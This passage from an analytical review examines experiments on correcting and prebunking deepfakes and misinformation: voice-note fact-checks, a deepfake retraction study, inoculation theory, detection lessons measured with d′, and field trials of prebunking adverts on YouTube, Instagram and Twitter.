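| 90 | 0.95 points | 14% |
| 200 | 0.63 points | 26% |
| 890 | 0.30 points | 80% |

With groups of 50, nine experiments out of ten would miss the gap. The tenth would exaggerate it, because an observed gap has to reach about 0.89 points, three times the true value, to count as significant. If the correction lowered belief by a full point, an experiment with groups of 50 would usually detect that effect in both text and audio but find no significant difference between the two. Researchers could then easily conclude that the form doesn't matter, although the experiment had little chance of showing that it does.

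A recording can be "harder to correct" than text because the correction lowers belief by fewer points or because a larger share of the claim's influence remains afterward. To tell these apart, a study also needs a fifth group that never meets the claim. In an invented example, that group's average belief is 2.5. Readers average 4.0 without a correction and 3.0 with one, and listeners average 4.6 and 3.6. The correction lowers belief by one point in both forms, but a third of the text's influence remains (0.5 of 1.5 points), compared with about half of the recording's (1.1 of 2.1 points). A politician hurt by the recording would care more about the influence that remains than about the equal drop in points.

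The experiment would also need several recordings, since the results in Groh's experiment varied so much from speech to speech. The researchers would have to choose between a written and a spoken correction. A written correction matches the format of the transcript but not of the recording, and some evidence suggests that a spoken one works better.

### Fact-checks by voice message and podcast

That evidence comes from *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* (Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues, 2022), which covers the same research as the Shorenstein Center's report. Participants in India and Pakistan rated how much they believed a false story that suited their politics. They then got a fact-check as text, an image or a voice message, and rated the story again. The researchers asked them to imagine that the fact-check came from a friend, relative or acquaintance they had named earlier.

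Voice messages held people's interest better than the other forms and lowered belief more. According to the Shorenstein Center, the difference in belief was clear in India (p = 0.007) and borderline in Pakistan (p = 0.058). About half of the 1,799 Indian and 2,003 Pakistani participants failed the attention checks, which is a concern because the experiment was about attention. Participants gave their second rating immediately, so the advantage may not last.

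Pasquetto's team suggests that voice messages are familiar and effortless for people who send them all day, and that a voice feels more personal, but the experiment did not test these explanations. El-Masri and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that people find audio messages on WhatsApp more credible than text or images. But it used audio only for the corrections, so it can't show whether false audio is harder to correct.

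Participants were more willing to pass on a fact-check from someone close to them or from a political ally. This matters a lot on WhatsApp, where a fact-check has to spread from group to group as the rumour does.

Written messages did better in a much longer trial in South Africa. For six months from late 2020, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent people three fact-checks every two weeks over WhatsApp. Some got a one-sentence summary of each, with a link. Others got a six-to-eight-minute podcast in which two hosts discussed the claims, a version cut to four to six minutes, or a full-length version in which the hosts also sympathised with people who had been fooled. A control group got nothing. Most recipients could earn a little extra money by answering quizzes about the fact-checks, and without that incentive the messages had little effect.

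About 4,500 people completed the final survey. Those with the incentive became slightly better (0.06 standard deviations) at telling true stories from false ones that Africa Check had never covered. The gain came mainly from the one-sentence texts and the sympathetic podcast. Only the texts increased people's reported willingness to follow COVID-19 precautions (by 0.16 standard deviations). This isn't because people ignored the podcasts, since those in the podcast groups were 36 percentage points more likely than the control group to say they had listened.

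The two results are compatible. Pasquetto's participants heard a fact-check of a claim they had just seen, while participants in the South African trial were surveyed about new claims months later. The South African trial also compared a one-sentence text with podcast conversations lasting several minutes, and no group received the same sentence as a short voice note. The difference may therefore have more to do with length than with voice.

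Spoken corrections can also fail when listeners are distracted, and people like voice messages because they can listen while doing something else. In *Listening to Misinformation while Driving* (Sanderson, Bowden and colleagues, 2023), participants heard corrections in a driving simulator, and some also had to do arithmetic as the corrections played. A single correction had no effect on those doing arithmetic. Several corrections worked better than one, even though each repeated the falsehood. The experiment had no written corrections for comparison.

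Strangers may not listen to corrections that are broadcast to them. Daly and Jarrette (2025), in *Design of audio ads to prebunk misinformation and promote civil discourse*, wrote comic sketches to run as podcast advertisements and tried one on 99 students. The audio-only version had mixed results, and 52 of the 73 students who listened to podcasts said they always skipped the advertisements. Daly and Jarrette do cite a success in Sierra Leone, where researchers used audio dramas to correct health misconceptions.

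### A deepfake that retracts a falsehood

Corrections work better when they come from the source of the falsehood, but politicians rarely retract their own claims. In *Fighting fake news with fake faces*, Lu (2025) tested deepfakes of a politician retracting their own false claim. The experiment used video, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the voice.

Lu showed each of 1,346 people one of four videos of Donald Trump. Three were deepfakes in which Trump took back false statements about wind energy, one in a serious tone, one with biting satire and one with gentler humour. The fourth was a real clip of Trump talking about government spending. Compared with the real clip, all three deepfakes lowered belief in the false statements but did not change support for policies. Among Trump's supporters, the gentler humour worked better than the satire, apparently because it provoked fewer counterarguments.

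According to Scherer in *Funny deepfake videos can reduce misinformation beliefs*, an article from Harvard's school of public health, nearly 80 percent of participants recognised that the video was fake. This fits the finding by Hughes and colleagues that people who spot a deepfake still absorb what it conveys. The control clip was about an unrelated topic, so the experiment can't show whether the fake Trump worked better than an ordinary narrator reading the same corrections.

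Scherer asks whether it is ethical to use a deceptive technology to spread the truth. The concern is strongest for the roughly one in five viewers who didn't recognise the fake. They could come away with a more accurate view of wind turbines but a false belief that Trump had changed his mind. Trump never agreed to the retraction, and fact-checkers who fabricate a politician's words would find it harder to object when others do the same. If most of the effect comes from viewers who know the video is fake, an openly labelled parody could keep much of the benefit without deceiving anyone.

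## Prebunking experiments with deepfakes

Labels and fact-checks depend on someone first identifying a particular fake. Prebunking can start earlier and address either fakes in general or a specific one that somebody expects. Most prebunking draws on inoculation theory, which is much older than deepfakes.

### Inoculation theory

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) argued that people tend to avoid arguments against what they believe. They stay confident in beliefs they have never had to defend, then give way when they meet a strong argument. McGuire compared them to someone raised in a germ-free environment. A weak dose of the opposing argument, together with a refutation, should work like a vaccine.

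He tested this on 168 students, using health beliefs that almost nobody questioned, such as the idea that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. Some students read an essay that raised two objections (such as that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities) and refuted them. They then read a strong attack on the belief, which used either the same two objections or two new ones. Others read the attack first and the refutation afterwards.

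| What students read | Average belief, 1 to 15 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Refutation, then an attack with the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then an attack with new objections | 9.96 |
| Attack, then a refutation of the same objections | 12.31 |

The attack alone lowered scores by 2.5 points. Refuting the same objections beforehand prevented almost nine tenths of that loss, while refuting different objections prevented almost none. McGuire notes that other experiments had found some protection against new arguments, though less than against ones already refuted. The refutation worked as well after the attack as before it, so prebunking had no advantage over correction. But everything happened within two hours, so participants had little time to forget either the prebunking or the correction.

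Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the earliest inoculation experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands and waited two to seven days before challenging the students' beliefs. Students who had read objections to their beliefs along with refutations held on to those beliefs better than students who had read only supporting arguments or nothing. Fransen and colleagues excluded anyone who doubted the beliefs at the start, as the theory requires, so the result applies to beliefs nearly everyone accepts, and few opinions about politicians are that widely shared.

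A modern inoculation usually has two parts, a forewarning that someone may try to manipulate you and a refutation of what they will say. The forewarning is meant to create a sense of threat, which separates inoculation from literacy training, according to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (2026). In passive inoculation people read or hear the refutation, and in active inoculation they come up with counterarguments themselves, often in a game.

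The American Psychological Association's 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, also distinguishes issue-based inoculation, which rebuts one false claim, from technique-based inoculation, which explains a trick that many falsehoods share. McGuire's result on new objections shows why the technique-based kind is attractive, since prebunkers rarely know what the next fake will say.

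The vaccine analogy fits deepfakes less well because, unlike the Illinois students, someone who watches a fake confession by a stranger has no existing belief to defend. Prebunkers usually try instead to improve viewers' ability to judge whether a recording is genuine.

### A text or a game before a political deepfake

Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, tested both passive and active prebunking. Participants read a text about political deepfakes (passive), played an interactive game (active) or got no preparation. They then watched a deepfake of Joe Biden or Donald Trump that either supported or opposed their own view on the issue.

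Inoculation made people more aware of deepfakes, more inclined to debunk them and look for further information, and less likely to find the videos credible. However, people whose deepfake argued against their own view ended up agreeing with its false message more than people whose deepfake supported their view. Every group watched a deepfake, so the experiment can't show how far the videos moved anyone from the view they would otherwise have held. People who already share a view also have little room to agree with it more, which may account for some of the difference. Still, lower credibility evidently did not determine whether people accepted the message, much as viewers who knew John Carter's confession was fake went on suspecting him.

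One of the researchers wrote in the Conway Daily Sun that texts and games both improve people's ability to spot political deepfakes, but the experiment doesn't quite establish that. Nobody in the six groups watched a genuine video, so the experiment can't show whether the lessons made the deepfake less credible by teaching people to recognise fakes or by making them distrust every video.

### Better judgement or more doubt

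In an invented example, viewers call 50 percent of fakes and 20 percent of genuine clips fake before a lesson on deepfakes. After it, they call 65 percent of fakes and 35 percent of genuine clips fake. A test using only fakes would show a 15-point improvement. But the simple discernment measure from the detection tests, which subtracts the percentage for genuine clips from the percentage for fakes, is 30 points both times.

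Researchers often use a more refined measure called d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory. Suppose each clip gives a viewer some feeling of how fake it is. The feelings produced by genuine clips form a bell curve, and those produced by fakes form another one further up the scale. The viewer says "fake" whenever the feeling passes a personal threshold. d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

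d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of genuine clips called fake)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(20%) is −0.84.

Before the lesson: d′ = 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84

After the lesson: d′ = 0.385 − (−0.385) = 0.77

The viewers catch more fakes and yet are slightly worse at telling fake from real. The lesson has lowered their threshold. A second measure, c, tracks this:

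c = −[z(share of fakes called fake) + z(share of genuine clips called fake)] ÷ 2

It falls from 0.42, which indicates a reluctance to call anything fake, to 0, which indicates no tendency either way. A negative value would indicate a tendency to answer "fake".

Lowering the threshold does most harm where fakes are rare. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, give a formula for the chance that a clip really is fake when a viewer thinks it is. If H is the share of fakes called fake, F the share of genuine clips called fake, and p the share of fakes among everything the viewer watches, then

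chance = (H × p) ÷ (H × p + F × (1 − p))

In an experiment where half the clips are fake, the hypothetical lesson lowers the chance that a clip the viewer judges fake is actually fake, from 71 to 65 percent. In a feed where one clip in a hundred is fake, that chance falls from 2.5 to 1.8 percent. For every 1,000 clips in that feed, the viewer catches one or two more fakes and wrongly doubts about 150 more genuine clips.

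#### The dispute over inoculation

Researchers disagree about how much of prebunking's apparent success reflects a better ability to tell genuine news from fake. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found no effect on this ability in 2023. It also cites 2020 work by Guess and colleagues in which people did improve. Both kinds of news lost credibility, but genuine news lost less.

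The two sides partly disagree about what counts as success. If only the gap between true and false matters, the 2020 result is a success. Tulin and colleagues think such a lesson risks adding to already high distrust of journalism. But they accept that scepticism may be desirable in a crisis, when false information is common. In the formula, p is then larger, and a lower threshold can be sensible. It makes sense for someone who gets urgent calls asking for money to be suspicious, even if that means doubting a few genuine callers.

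Tulin and colleagues tested their own lesson on 897 Canadians in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about how AI tools can produce a fake news article and a photorealistic image of Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another learned how the same tools can make art, including a poem. A control group watched nothing. All three groups then judged whether the events in eight news items, each with a headline and a picture, had happened. Half the items were genuine and half were AI-generated.

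The odds of calling an item fake were 16 percent higher after the disinformation video than in the control group, and the increase covered both genuine and fake items. The d′ values were almost identical, at 0.14 and 0.12, and so close to zero that people could hardly tell genuine items from fakes with or without the video. The video gave no tips on telling them apart. It worked much like a news report on the dangers of AI, and there is little reason to expect such a report to improve detection.

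The same distinction casts doubt on some impressive figures. Groh and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with 94 people in which media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. Participants judged 25 deepfakes but only 4 real videos, so if every video counted equally, someone who always answered "fake" would have scored 86 percent.

### General warnings

A general warning, a bare notice that deepfakes exist, is the shortest form of prebunking.

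Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested a warning about deepfakes on both fake and genuine videos. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched a fictional politician call for a law that would make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the actor's real performance and half saw a deepfake of it. Some participants read a warning above the video that computers can now alter footage convincingly enough to make people appear to say things they never said. Everyone then rated their agreement that the video was a deepfake, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

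The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and suspicion of the real video by 0.73 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Viewers who got no warning also couldn't tell the two versions apart. The deepfake used the same actor's face, taken from other footage, so there was very little to notice. A general warning might work better with clumsier fakes.

The second experiment used only a genuine video. In a 2002 debate, the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect "a woman's right to choose", an unusual position in his party. Ternovski and colleagues showed the clip to 1,925 people who knew that Romney was a Republican. Some first saw a warning about deepfakes that was true and did not mention Romney. Of these viewers, 34.6 percent agreed that the video was a deepfake, compared with 24.2 percent of those who saw no warning. Warned viewers were also 14.1 percentage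 points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

The warning's position may have exaggerated its effect. Viewers who saw a notice beginning "WARNING" directly above a clip could reasonably have taken it as a comment on that clip. Ternovski and colleagues also point out that in ordinary life, much more time may pass between hearing about deepfakes and watching a politician, although people may hear such warnings repeatedly.

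#### Told that a fake is present

Lewis and colleagues gave people more than a general warning. They showed 365 people in the United Kingdom five clips of the actor Tom Cruise, exactly one of which was a deepfake, and told them beforehand that at least one was. Only 21.6 percent picked the deepfake alone, and 45 percent picked more than one clip, so they identified at least one genuine video as fake.

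The 21.6 percent figure understates participants' ability to detect the fake. Among people who picked a single clip, 39.3 percent chose the right one, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Lewis and colleagues also calculate that someone who judges each video correctly 65 percent of the time would get all five right only 11.6 percent of the time (0.65⁵). The words "at least one" also implied that there might be several fakes. Participants showed some ability to detect the fake, but far too little for a viewer to work out alone which clip a warning refers to.

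Lewis and colleagues suspect that the warning made people doubt genuine clips, but they can't measure this because their unwarned groups answered a different question, whether anything in the clips seemed out of the ordinary. Of the unwarned people who had seen the deepfake, 32.9 percent said yes, compared with 34.1 percent of those who had seen only genuine clips. Participants who already knew about deepfakes were more likely to say yes, but they were no better at noticing the actual deepfake.

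#### Less guilt without more suspicion

In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment with the bribery confession, a general warning lowered Carter's guilt ratings without making viewers more likely to think the video was fake. The drop was about twice as large for the deepfake as for the genuine video, but that difference could be due to chance. Suspicion of the deepfake barely changed (0.27 without the warning, 0.18 with it), and suspicion of the genuine video, if anything, fell (0.33 without the warning, −0.18 with it).

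Sample size explains part of the conflict with Ternovski's results. Clark and Lewandowsky had about 40 people in each group. Their confidence interval for the deepfake includes an effect as large as the one Ternovski and colleagues found, but their interval for the genuine video does not. Another possible reason, which neither team tested, is that Ternovski's politicians said surprising things. A viewer who wonders why a Republican is defending abortion rights may decide that the video is a deepfake, while a man boasting about a bribe in a bar doesn't raise the same question.

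Clark and Lewandowsky think a general warning may create uncertainty that makes viewers draw weaker conclusions from any video, and they suggest avoiding such warnings. Their results are somewhat more favorable to general warnings than this advice implies, because the general warning worked about as well on the deepfake as the specific one did. But most videos people watch are genuine, and lowering confidence in those only does harm.

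General advice may also have little effect. According to Petrova, media literacy warnings made almost no measurable difference in the experiment with fake speeches by Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma.

### Five lessons on spotting fake images

Lessons with concrete tips have done better than warnings, at least on still images. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to none. One lesson gave written tips on five kinds of error, such as merged fingers, overly glossy skin, garbled text and impossible shadows. Another added an example image to each tip. The third was a game in which players clicked on the errors against the clock. The fourth gave ten rounds of practice with feedback but no tips, and the fifth was a paragraph on how image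 generators work.

Participants then judged ten fake images and five real ones. Geissler and colleagues later preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and repeated the whole study with 600 new people. The table gives the results immediately after the lessons. The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from group averages.

| Lesson | Fakes caught (first study) | Real images called fake | d′ | Fakes caught (repeat) | Real images called fake | d′ |
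|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 16% | 1.28 | 68% | 17% | 1.45 |
| Written tips | 69% | 17% | 1.44 | 80% | 22% | 1.59 |
| Tips with example images | 74% | 20% | 1.49 | 81% | 17% | 1.84 |
| Game | 66% | 19% | 1.30 | 78% | 25% | 1.43 |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 16% | 1.26 | 69% | 15% | 1.54 |
| How generators work | 64% | 16% | 1.37 | 72% | 20% | 1.43 |

Tips with example images improved judgement most in both studies, followed by written tips. In the repeat study, people who played the game caught 9 points more fakes than people with no lesson, but they also called 8.5 points more real images fake. Their d′ was no higher, so they were no better at telling fakes from real images. Every image in the game was fake, so the score and timer may have rewarded players for finding errors whether or not there were any. Practice with feedback included real images, and people who got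 it were no more likely to call real images fake, but ten rounds were apparently too few to teach them much.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons don't make people more sceptical of real images. The first study doesn't support that conclusion for the lesson that used tips with example images. Accuracy on real images was 4 points lower than without a lesson, with an interval from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 1. They tested whether any change was smaller than 5 points, and the result was inconclusive. In the repeat study, average accuracy barely changed with this lesson, which is more reassuring, but the interval was also wide.

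Two weeks later, most of the benefit was gone. In the first study, no lesson still had a statistically significant effect on how many fakes people caught. In the repeat study, only the tips with example images did. People who had seen those tips caught 78 percent of fakes, compared with 69 percent for people who had no lesson, but they also called slightly more real images fake (24 percent against 21). Their overall ability to tell real from fake, measured by d′, was 1.45 against 1.29, less than half the advantage they had on the first day.

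Longer training might have more lasting effects. *When fakes feel real* (2026) cites research in which brief training helped people tell fake images from real ones, and more comprehensive training produced lasting improvements. But Geissler and colleagues describe an experiment in which repeated lessons on synthetic faces led people to judge more faces synthetic, possibly because the training had included no real ones.

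None of this shows that the lessons would work on video or audio. Geissler and colleagues warn that people might apply image tips where they don't fit, or feel safer than they should about other types of fakes.

### When the visible flaws disappear

Four of the five tips in Geissler's lessons concern errors that image generators make, and generators are making fewer of them. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of studies that recorded where people look, found that fakes became harder to detect as they grew more realistic and showed fewer visible anomalies. In one of these studies, participants had more trouble with faces from newer generators than with faces from older ones. In Shykula's test of current video generators, viewers judged the best fakes to be fake about as often as they did real clips.

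Geissler and colleagues say that teachers can update their tips as new kinds of error appear, but this works only while there are errors to find. In signal detection terms, better generators move the bell curves for real and fake media closer together. Once the curves coincide, d′ is zero, and a lesson about appearance can only move the viewer's threshold for calling something fake. Ternovski's deepfake of the essential-oils politician was already close to this point, which may be why a warning could only spread doubt. Old tips could also do harm, since a viewer who has learned to look for merged fingers may take normal hands as proof that a picture is real.

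The fifth tip, to be wary of implausible scenes such as the Pope in a fashionable puffer jacket, doesn't depend on the quality of the fake. But it doesn't help with fakes of plausible scenes, and it misleads when real people do surprising things. It would have led viewers to reject the genuine video of Romney's promise.

Teachers can instead direct people to evidence outside the recording, such as who posted it and whether anyone else reports the event. Ternovski and colleagues suggest that future training could teach people to pay attention to the source. Geissler and colleagues say checks like a reverse image search can work but are too slow and demanding for everyday use, because people have to repeat them for each suspicious picture.

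When someone can guess what a fake will show, prebunking can also prepare people for its content, as Ukraine's warning did in March 2022. Prebunking could also teach people about the continued influence effect. *Vaccination against misinformation* (2022) reports that inoculation reduces the effect. Nobody appears to have tried such a lesson on deepfakes, although it would be meant for people like the viewers who knew that Carter's confession was fake and judged him by it anyway.

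Lewis and colleagues conclude that if viewers can't tell a fake by looking, they have to rely on somebody else's verdict, so a label helps only people who trust whoever attached it. They worry that many viewers will dismiss such labels as politically motivated.

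## Field trials of prebunking

Participants in laboratory experiments on prebunking sit through the whole lesson, but people scrolling through a feed can skip it. To test whether prebunking still works under those conditions, researchers have shown short videos as paid adverts to ordinary users of YouTube, Instagram and Twitter. Google's Jigsaw unit helped make the videos for all the trials described here and funded the Instagram and European studies. The videos taught people to recognise tricks that many falsehoods share, an approach called technique-based inoculation. None of them dealt mainly with fake recordings.

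### YouTube

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, ran two animated videos as advertisements for 15 days, shown to American adults who had recently watched political or news videos. One video explained emotionally manipulative language, and the other explained false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. The advertisements reached about 5.4 million people, and 967,347 of them (18 percent) watched for at least 30 seconds.

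YouTube then asked a random 30 percent of those viewers one question within 24 hours, typically after about 18 hours. Each person saw a headline, such as "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem", and chose which technique it contained from four answers. A control group with similar demographics answered the same questions without seeing a video. A total of 22,632 people answered.

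Viewers picked the right technique about 5 percent more often. The researchers measured the difference with Cohen's h, which compares two shares:

h = 2 arcsin √(share correct with the video) − 2 arcsin √(share correct without it)

Across all the headlines, the effect size h was 0.09, which corresponds to at most 4.5 percentage points. Before the trial, the team had set 0.10 as the smallest effect it would consider meaningful. The video on false dichotomies had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05). In the laboratory, the same two videos had improved recognition by 0.68 and 0.49 standard deviations, so the effect on the platform was roughly a sixth as large.

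Even this small gain may be partly due to differences between the groups. The treated group excluded people who skipped the advertisement, but the control group included people who would have skipped it. Every headline in the quiz used a manipulation technique, so the quiz couldn't measure how well people told manipulative headlines from neutral ones.

### Instagram

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a trial on Instagram. In February 2025, 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 got a 19-second advertisement that warned them about emotional manipulation, using an invented headline that linked yoga to "terrifying full body cancer".

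Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers used birth months. Users who gave April, July or October as their birth month formed the control group and did not get the advertisement. Among the rest, only the 45,285 people who watched at least half of it counted as treated, 12 percent of those it reached. One to ten days later, both groups got a one-question quiz asking whether a made-up headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Each group gave 403 answers.

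In the treated group, 59.6 percent of viewers answered correctly, compared with 38.2 percent in the control group. The reported 21 is the difference in percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 14.6 to 28.0. In relative terms, treated viewers were 56 percent more likely to answer correctly.

Guessing between two answers would give the right one half the time. The treated group scored about 10 percentage points above that and the control group about 12 points below, so more than half of the gap between them comes from the control group's strangely poor score. "False dilemma" may have sounded more like the answer to a quiz, but a single question can't show whether that is the reason.

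The response rate was low, at 0.85 percent in the treated group and 0.34 percent in the control group. Five months later the researchers ran the quiz again, probably with different respondents from the same two groups, and found a gap of 22 points (66.4 against 44.0 percent). Van der Linden and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect lasted, and suggest that a single simple technique is easy to remember.

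Another possible explanation is that people who chose to watch half of an advertisement about manipulation were already better at spotting it, a difference that wouldn't fade. The researchers acknowledge this self-selection. They could have reduced the resulting bias by showing the control group an unrelated advertisement of the same length and counting only the people who watched half of it.

Even if the advertisement caused the whole gap, the gain applies only to the 12 percent who watched. If everyone else learned nothing, the average gain across all the people it reached was about 2.6 points. The same calculation for the YouTube trial gives about 0.8 points.

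### The European election campaign

The largest campaign ran from 15 May to 19 June 2024, around the European Parliament elections. Moonshot, a company that works against online harms, organised it with Google. It used three 50-second cartoons about scapegoating, discrediting (attacking a person or group to damage their reputation) and decontextualization (taking information out of context to mislead). The main audience was people aged 45 and over.

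*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the campaign reached more than 120 million YouTube users. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* gives the same number for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram together, which is probably right because Moonshot ran the campaign. Moonshot's appendix lists the reach of each video in each country, and the entries add up to about 124 million, so 120 million is not the number of different people reached. Someone who saw all three videos could be counted three times, and the number of different people could be below 50 million.

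#### The quiz on YouTube

Within 48 hours of seeing a video, some viewers were asked one question about the technique it had explained. Including the control groups, 304,565 people in France, Germany, Italy and Poland took part. Viewers recognised the technique 1.53 percentage points more often than people who hadn't seen the video. The discrediting video had no effect in Germany or Poland, and the scapegoating video had no effect in Poland.

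Moonshot multiplied these gains by the campaign's reach and concluded that at least 1.5 million viewers had become better at recognising manipulation. That estimate repeats the double counting and assumes that people who ignored the quiz learned as much as those who answered it.

#### The survey experiment

Biddlestone and colleagues tested the campaign's videos on 19,735 survey participants rather than on the campaign's own audience. The 13 online surveys ran in 12 countries in September and October 2024, about three months after the elections, and all participants were at least 45. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch either one of the campaign videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. Immediately afterwards, participants rated 16 or 18 short statements, some manipulative and some harmless.

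About 3 percent of the people who watched a prebunking video in the survey remembered seeing it, or another from the same campaign, in the previous three months. The advertisements had run in five of the surveyed countries, where more than half of the participants lived, but not in others.

The 50-second videos produced a real but very small gain in discernment, measured as the gap between people's manipulativeness ratings for manipulative and harmless statements (d of 0.08 to 0.12). Ratings of the harmless statements hardly changed. Of the 20-second versions, only the one on discrediting had a clear effect.

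Participants also had to name the technique in each statement or answer "none of the above". The paper reports larger gains on this task, with a d of 0.20 to 0.38 for the 50-second videos, but the measure is faulty. The researchers subtracted the share of harmless statements that people classified correctly from the share of manipulative statements that they classified correctly. Someone who got everything right would score zero, and someone who saw a manipulation technique in every statement could get the highest possible score.

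The separate results for the two kinds of statement allow a rough correction using the simple discernment measure from the detection tests. The table uses the paper's standard deviations to convert the results into percentage points.

| Video (50 seconds) | Change in correct answers, manipulative statements | Change in correct answers, harmless statements | Net gain in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
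| Scapegoating | +14 | −8 | +6 |
| Decontextualization | +12 | −7 | +4 |

(The discrediting video's results can't be converted the same way, because the paper reports an impossibly large standard deviation for its harmless statements.) Roughly half of the apparent improvement therefore came from viewers being more inclined to find a trick in any statement, harmless or not. Moonshot concludes that the videos did not make people distrust accurate information. The manipulativeness ratings support that claim, but the answers about techniques don't.

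The results also varied between countries. Ratings of manipulativeness became more discerning only in Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland.

### Whether people share less misinformation

People who can recognise a manipulation technique in a quiz may still share falsehoods. In the European surveys, the videos made people more willing to share harmless statements, but only one of the six videos made them less willing to share manipulative ones. The 50-second scapegoating video made them slightly more willing to share statements that used scapegoating. The surveys measured intentions to share rather than actual sharing, and the researchers asked about voting only to see whether voters and non-voters responded differently to the videos.

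*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials on Twitter that measured what people posted. The researchers identified hundreds of thousands of accounts that followed people whose tweets volunteers had marked as misinformation. They tried to show half of these accounts a 30-second video about emotional manipulation and the other half a video about how children learn, then collected the accounts' tweets and retweets. In the first trial, 0.47 percent of the tweets with links led to unreliable news sites in both groups. In the second, the manipulation video did not consistently change how much anger, fear or sadness people expressed in their tweets.

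The video may still have affected sharing, because few of the people in the analysis saw it. Twitter aimed the advertisements at only about 30 percent of the listed accounts, and about a quarter of those users saw the video, so it reached roughly 7.5 percent of the people in the analysis. If each viewer had cut their angry retweets by a tenth, the total for everyone in the analysis would have fallen by only 0.75 percent. When Roozenbeek and colleagues analysed the same data over different numbers of hours, they got statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Short-lived improvements reported in other field trials may be the same kind of noise, unless the researchers chose the time window beforehand.

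They also give a reason to expect small effects on sharing. A video can stop someone from sharing a falsehood only if they watched it, came across the falsehood before the lesson faded, and would otherwise have shared it without realizing it was false. Earlier research suggests that most people who share misinformation do so for political reasons or out of habit.

In simulated feeds, researchers know who saw the lesson, but the results conflict. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in the United Kingdom and found that inoculation reduced engagement with them more than "false" tags did. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results and noted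 that people who can name a technique when asked may not notice it unprompted.

### How fast the lessons fade

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five online experiments with 11,759 people to measure how the effects of prebunking fade. They compared a text that refuted one false claim about climate science, a game that taught six manipulation techniques, and a video about emotional language. Some participants got a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives each lesson's effect in standard deviations.

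| Lesson | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with the lesson repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on one claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game on six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video on one technique | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The game booster was a new version of the game. For the video, the researchers also tried two shorter boosters. One reminded people how to spot emotional manipulation, and the other only repeated the warning that misinformation was a threat. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 in the reminder group, larger than the video's effect on the first day, and 0.26 in the warning group. Across the experiments, people's memory of the lesson predicted its effect better than their motivation to resist misinformation did. A campaign that can afford a second advertisement should therefore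 use it to repeat the lesson.

The video kept 78 percent of its effect for a month without a booster, but this probably overstates how long the effect lasts in an advertising campaign. Participants took a test immediately after watching, and Maertens and colleagues found that such tests act as boosters. Users who see an advertisement get no such practice. In earlier work cited in the paper on the Twitter trials, the same video's effect on emotional language faded within 48 hours. On YouTube, much of the benefit may already have faded after a day's delay. The undiminished gap on Instagram after five months therefore seems more likely to reflect a difference in the kinds of people compared than a lesson they remembered.

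### What would carry over to deepfakes

Lessons about manipulation techniques apply to the message around a recording, such as who sent it, what they want and how they want the listener to feel. Most of the misleading voice notes from Lebanon sounded fearful or panicked. Someone who has learned to notice emotional pressure has a reason to pause before forwarding one, whether the voice is a lying stranger's or a clone of a minister's. Asking who benefits would have been just as useful when Zelensky appeared to order a surrender. These are reasonable extensions of the lessons, but the trials tested the lessons only on written headlines and statements.

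The lessons don't help people judge whether a recording is genuine. John Carter's fake confession, for example, contains no alarming language and no scapegoat. Discrediting is the only technique in the trials that might seem to fit, since the video damages his reputation, but genuine footage of a corrupt official does that too. A viewer who applied the lesson to both would become more suspicious of both but no better at telling them apart. Emotional pressure is also an unreliable clue, because real footage of a war or a disaster is frightening. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that a message can be highly emotional without being misleading.

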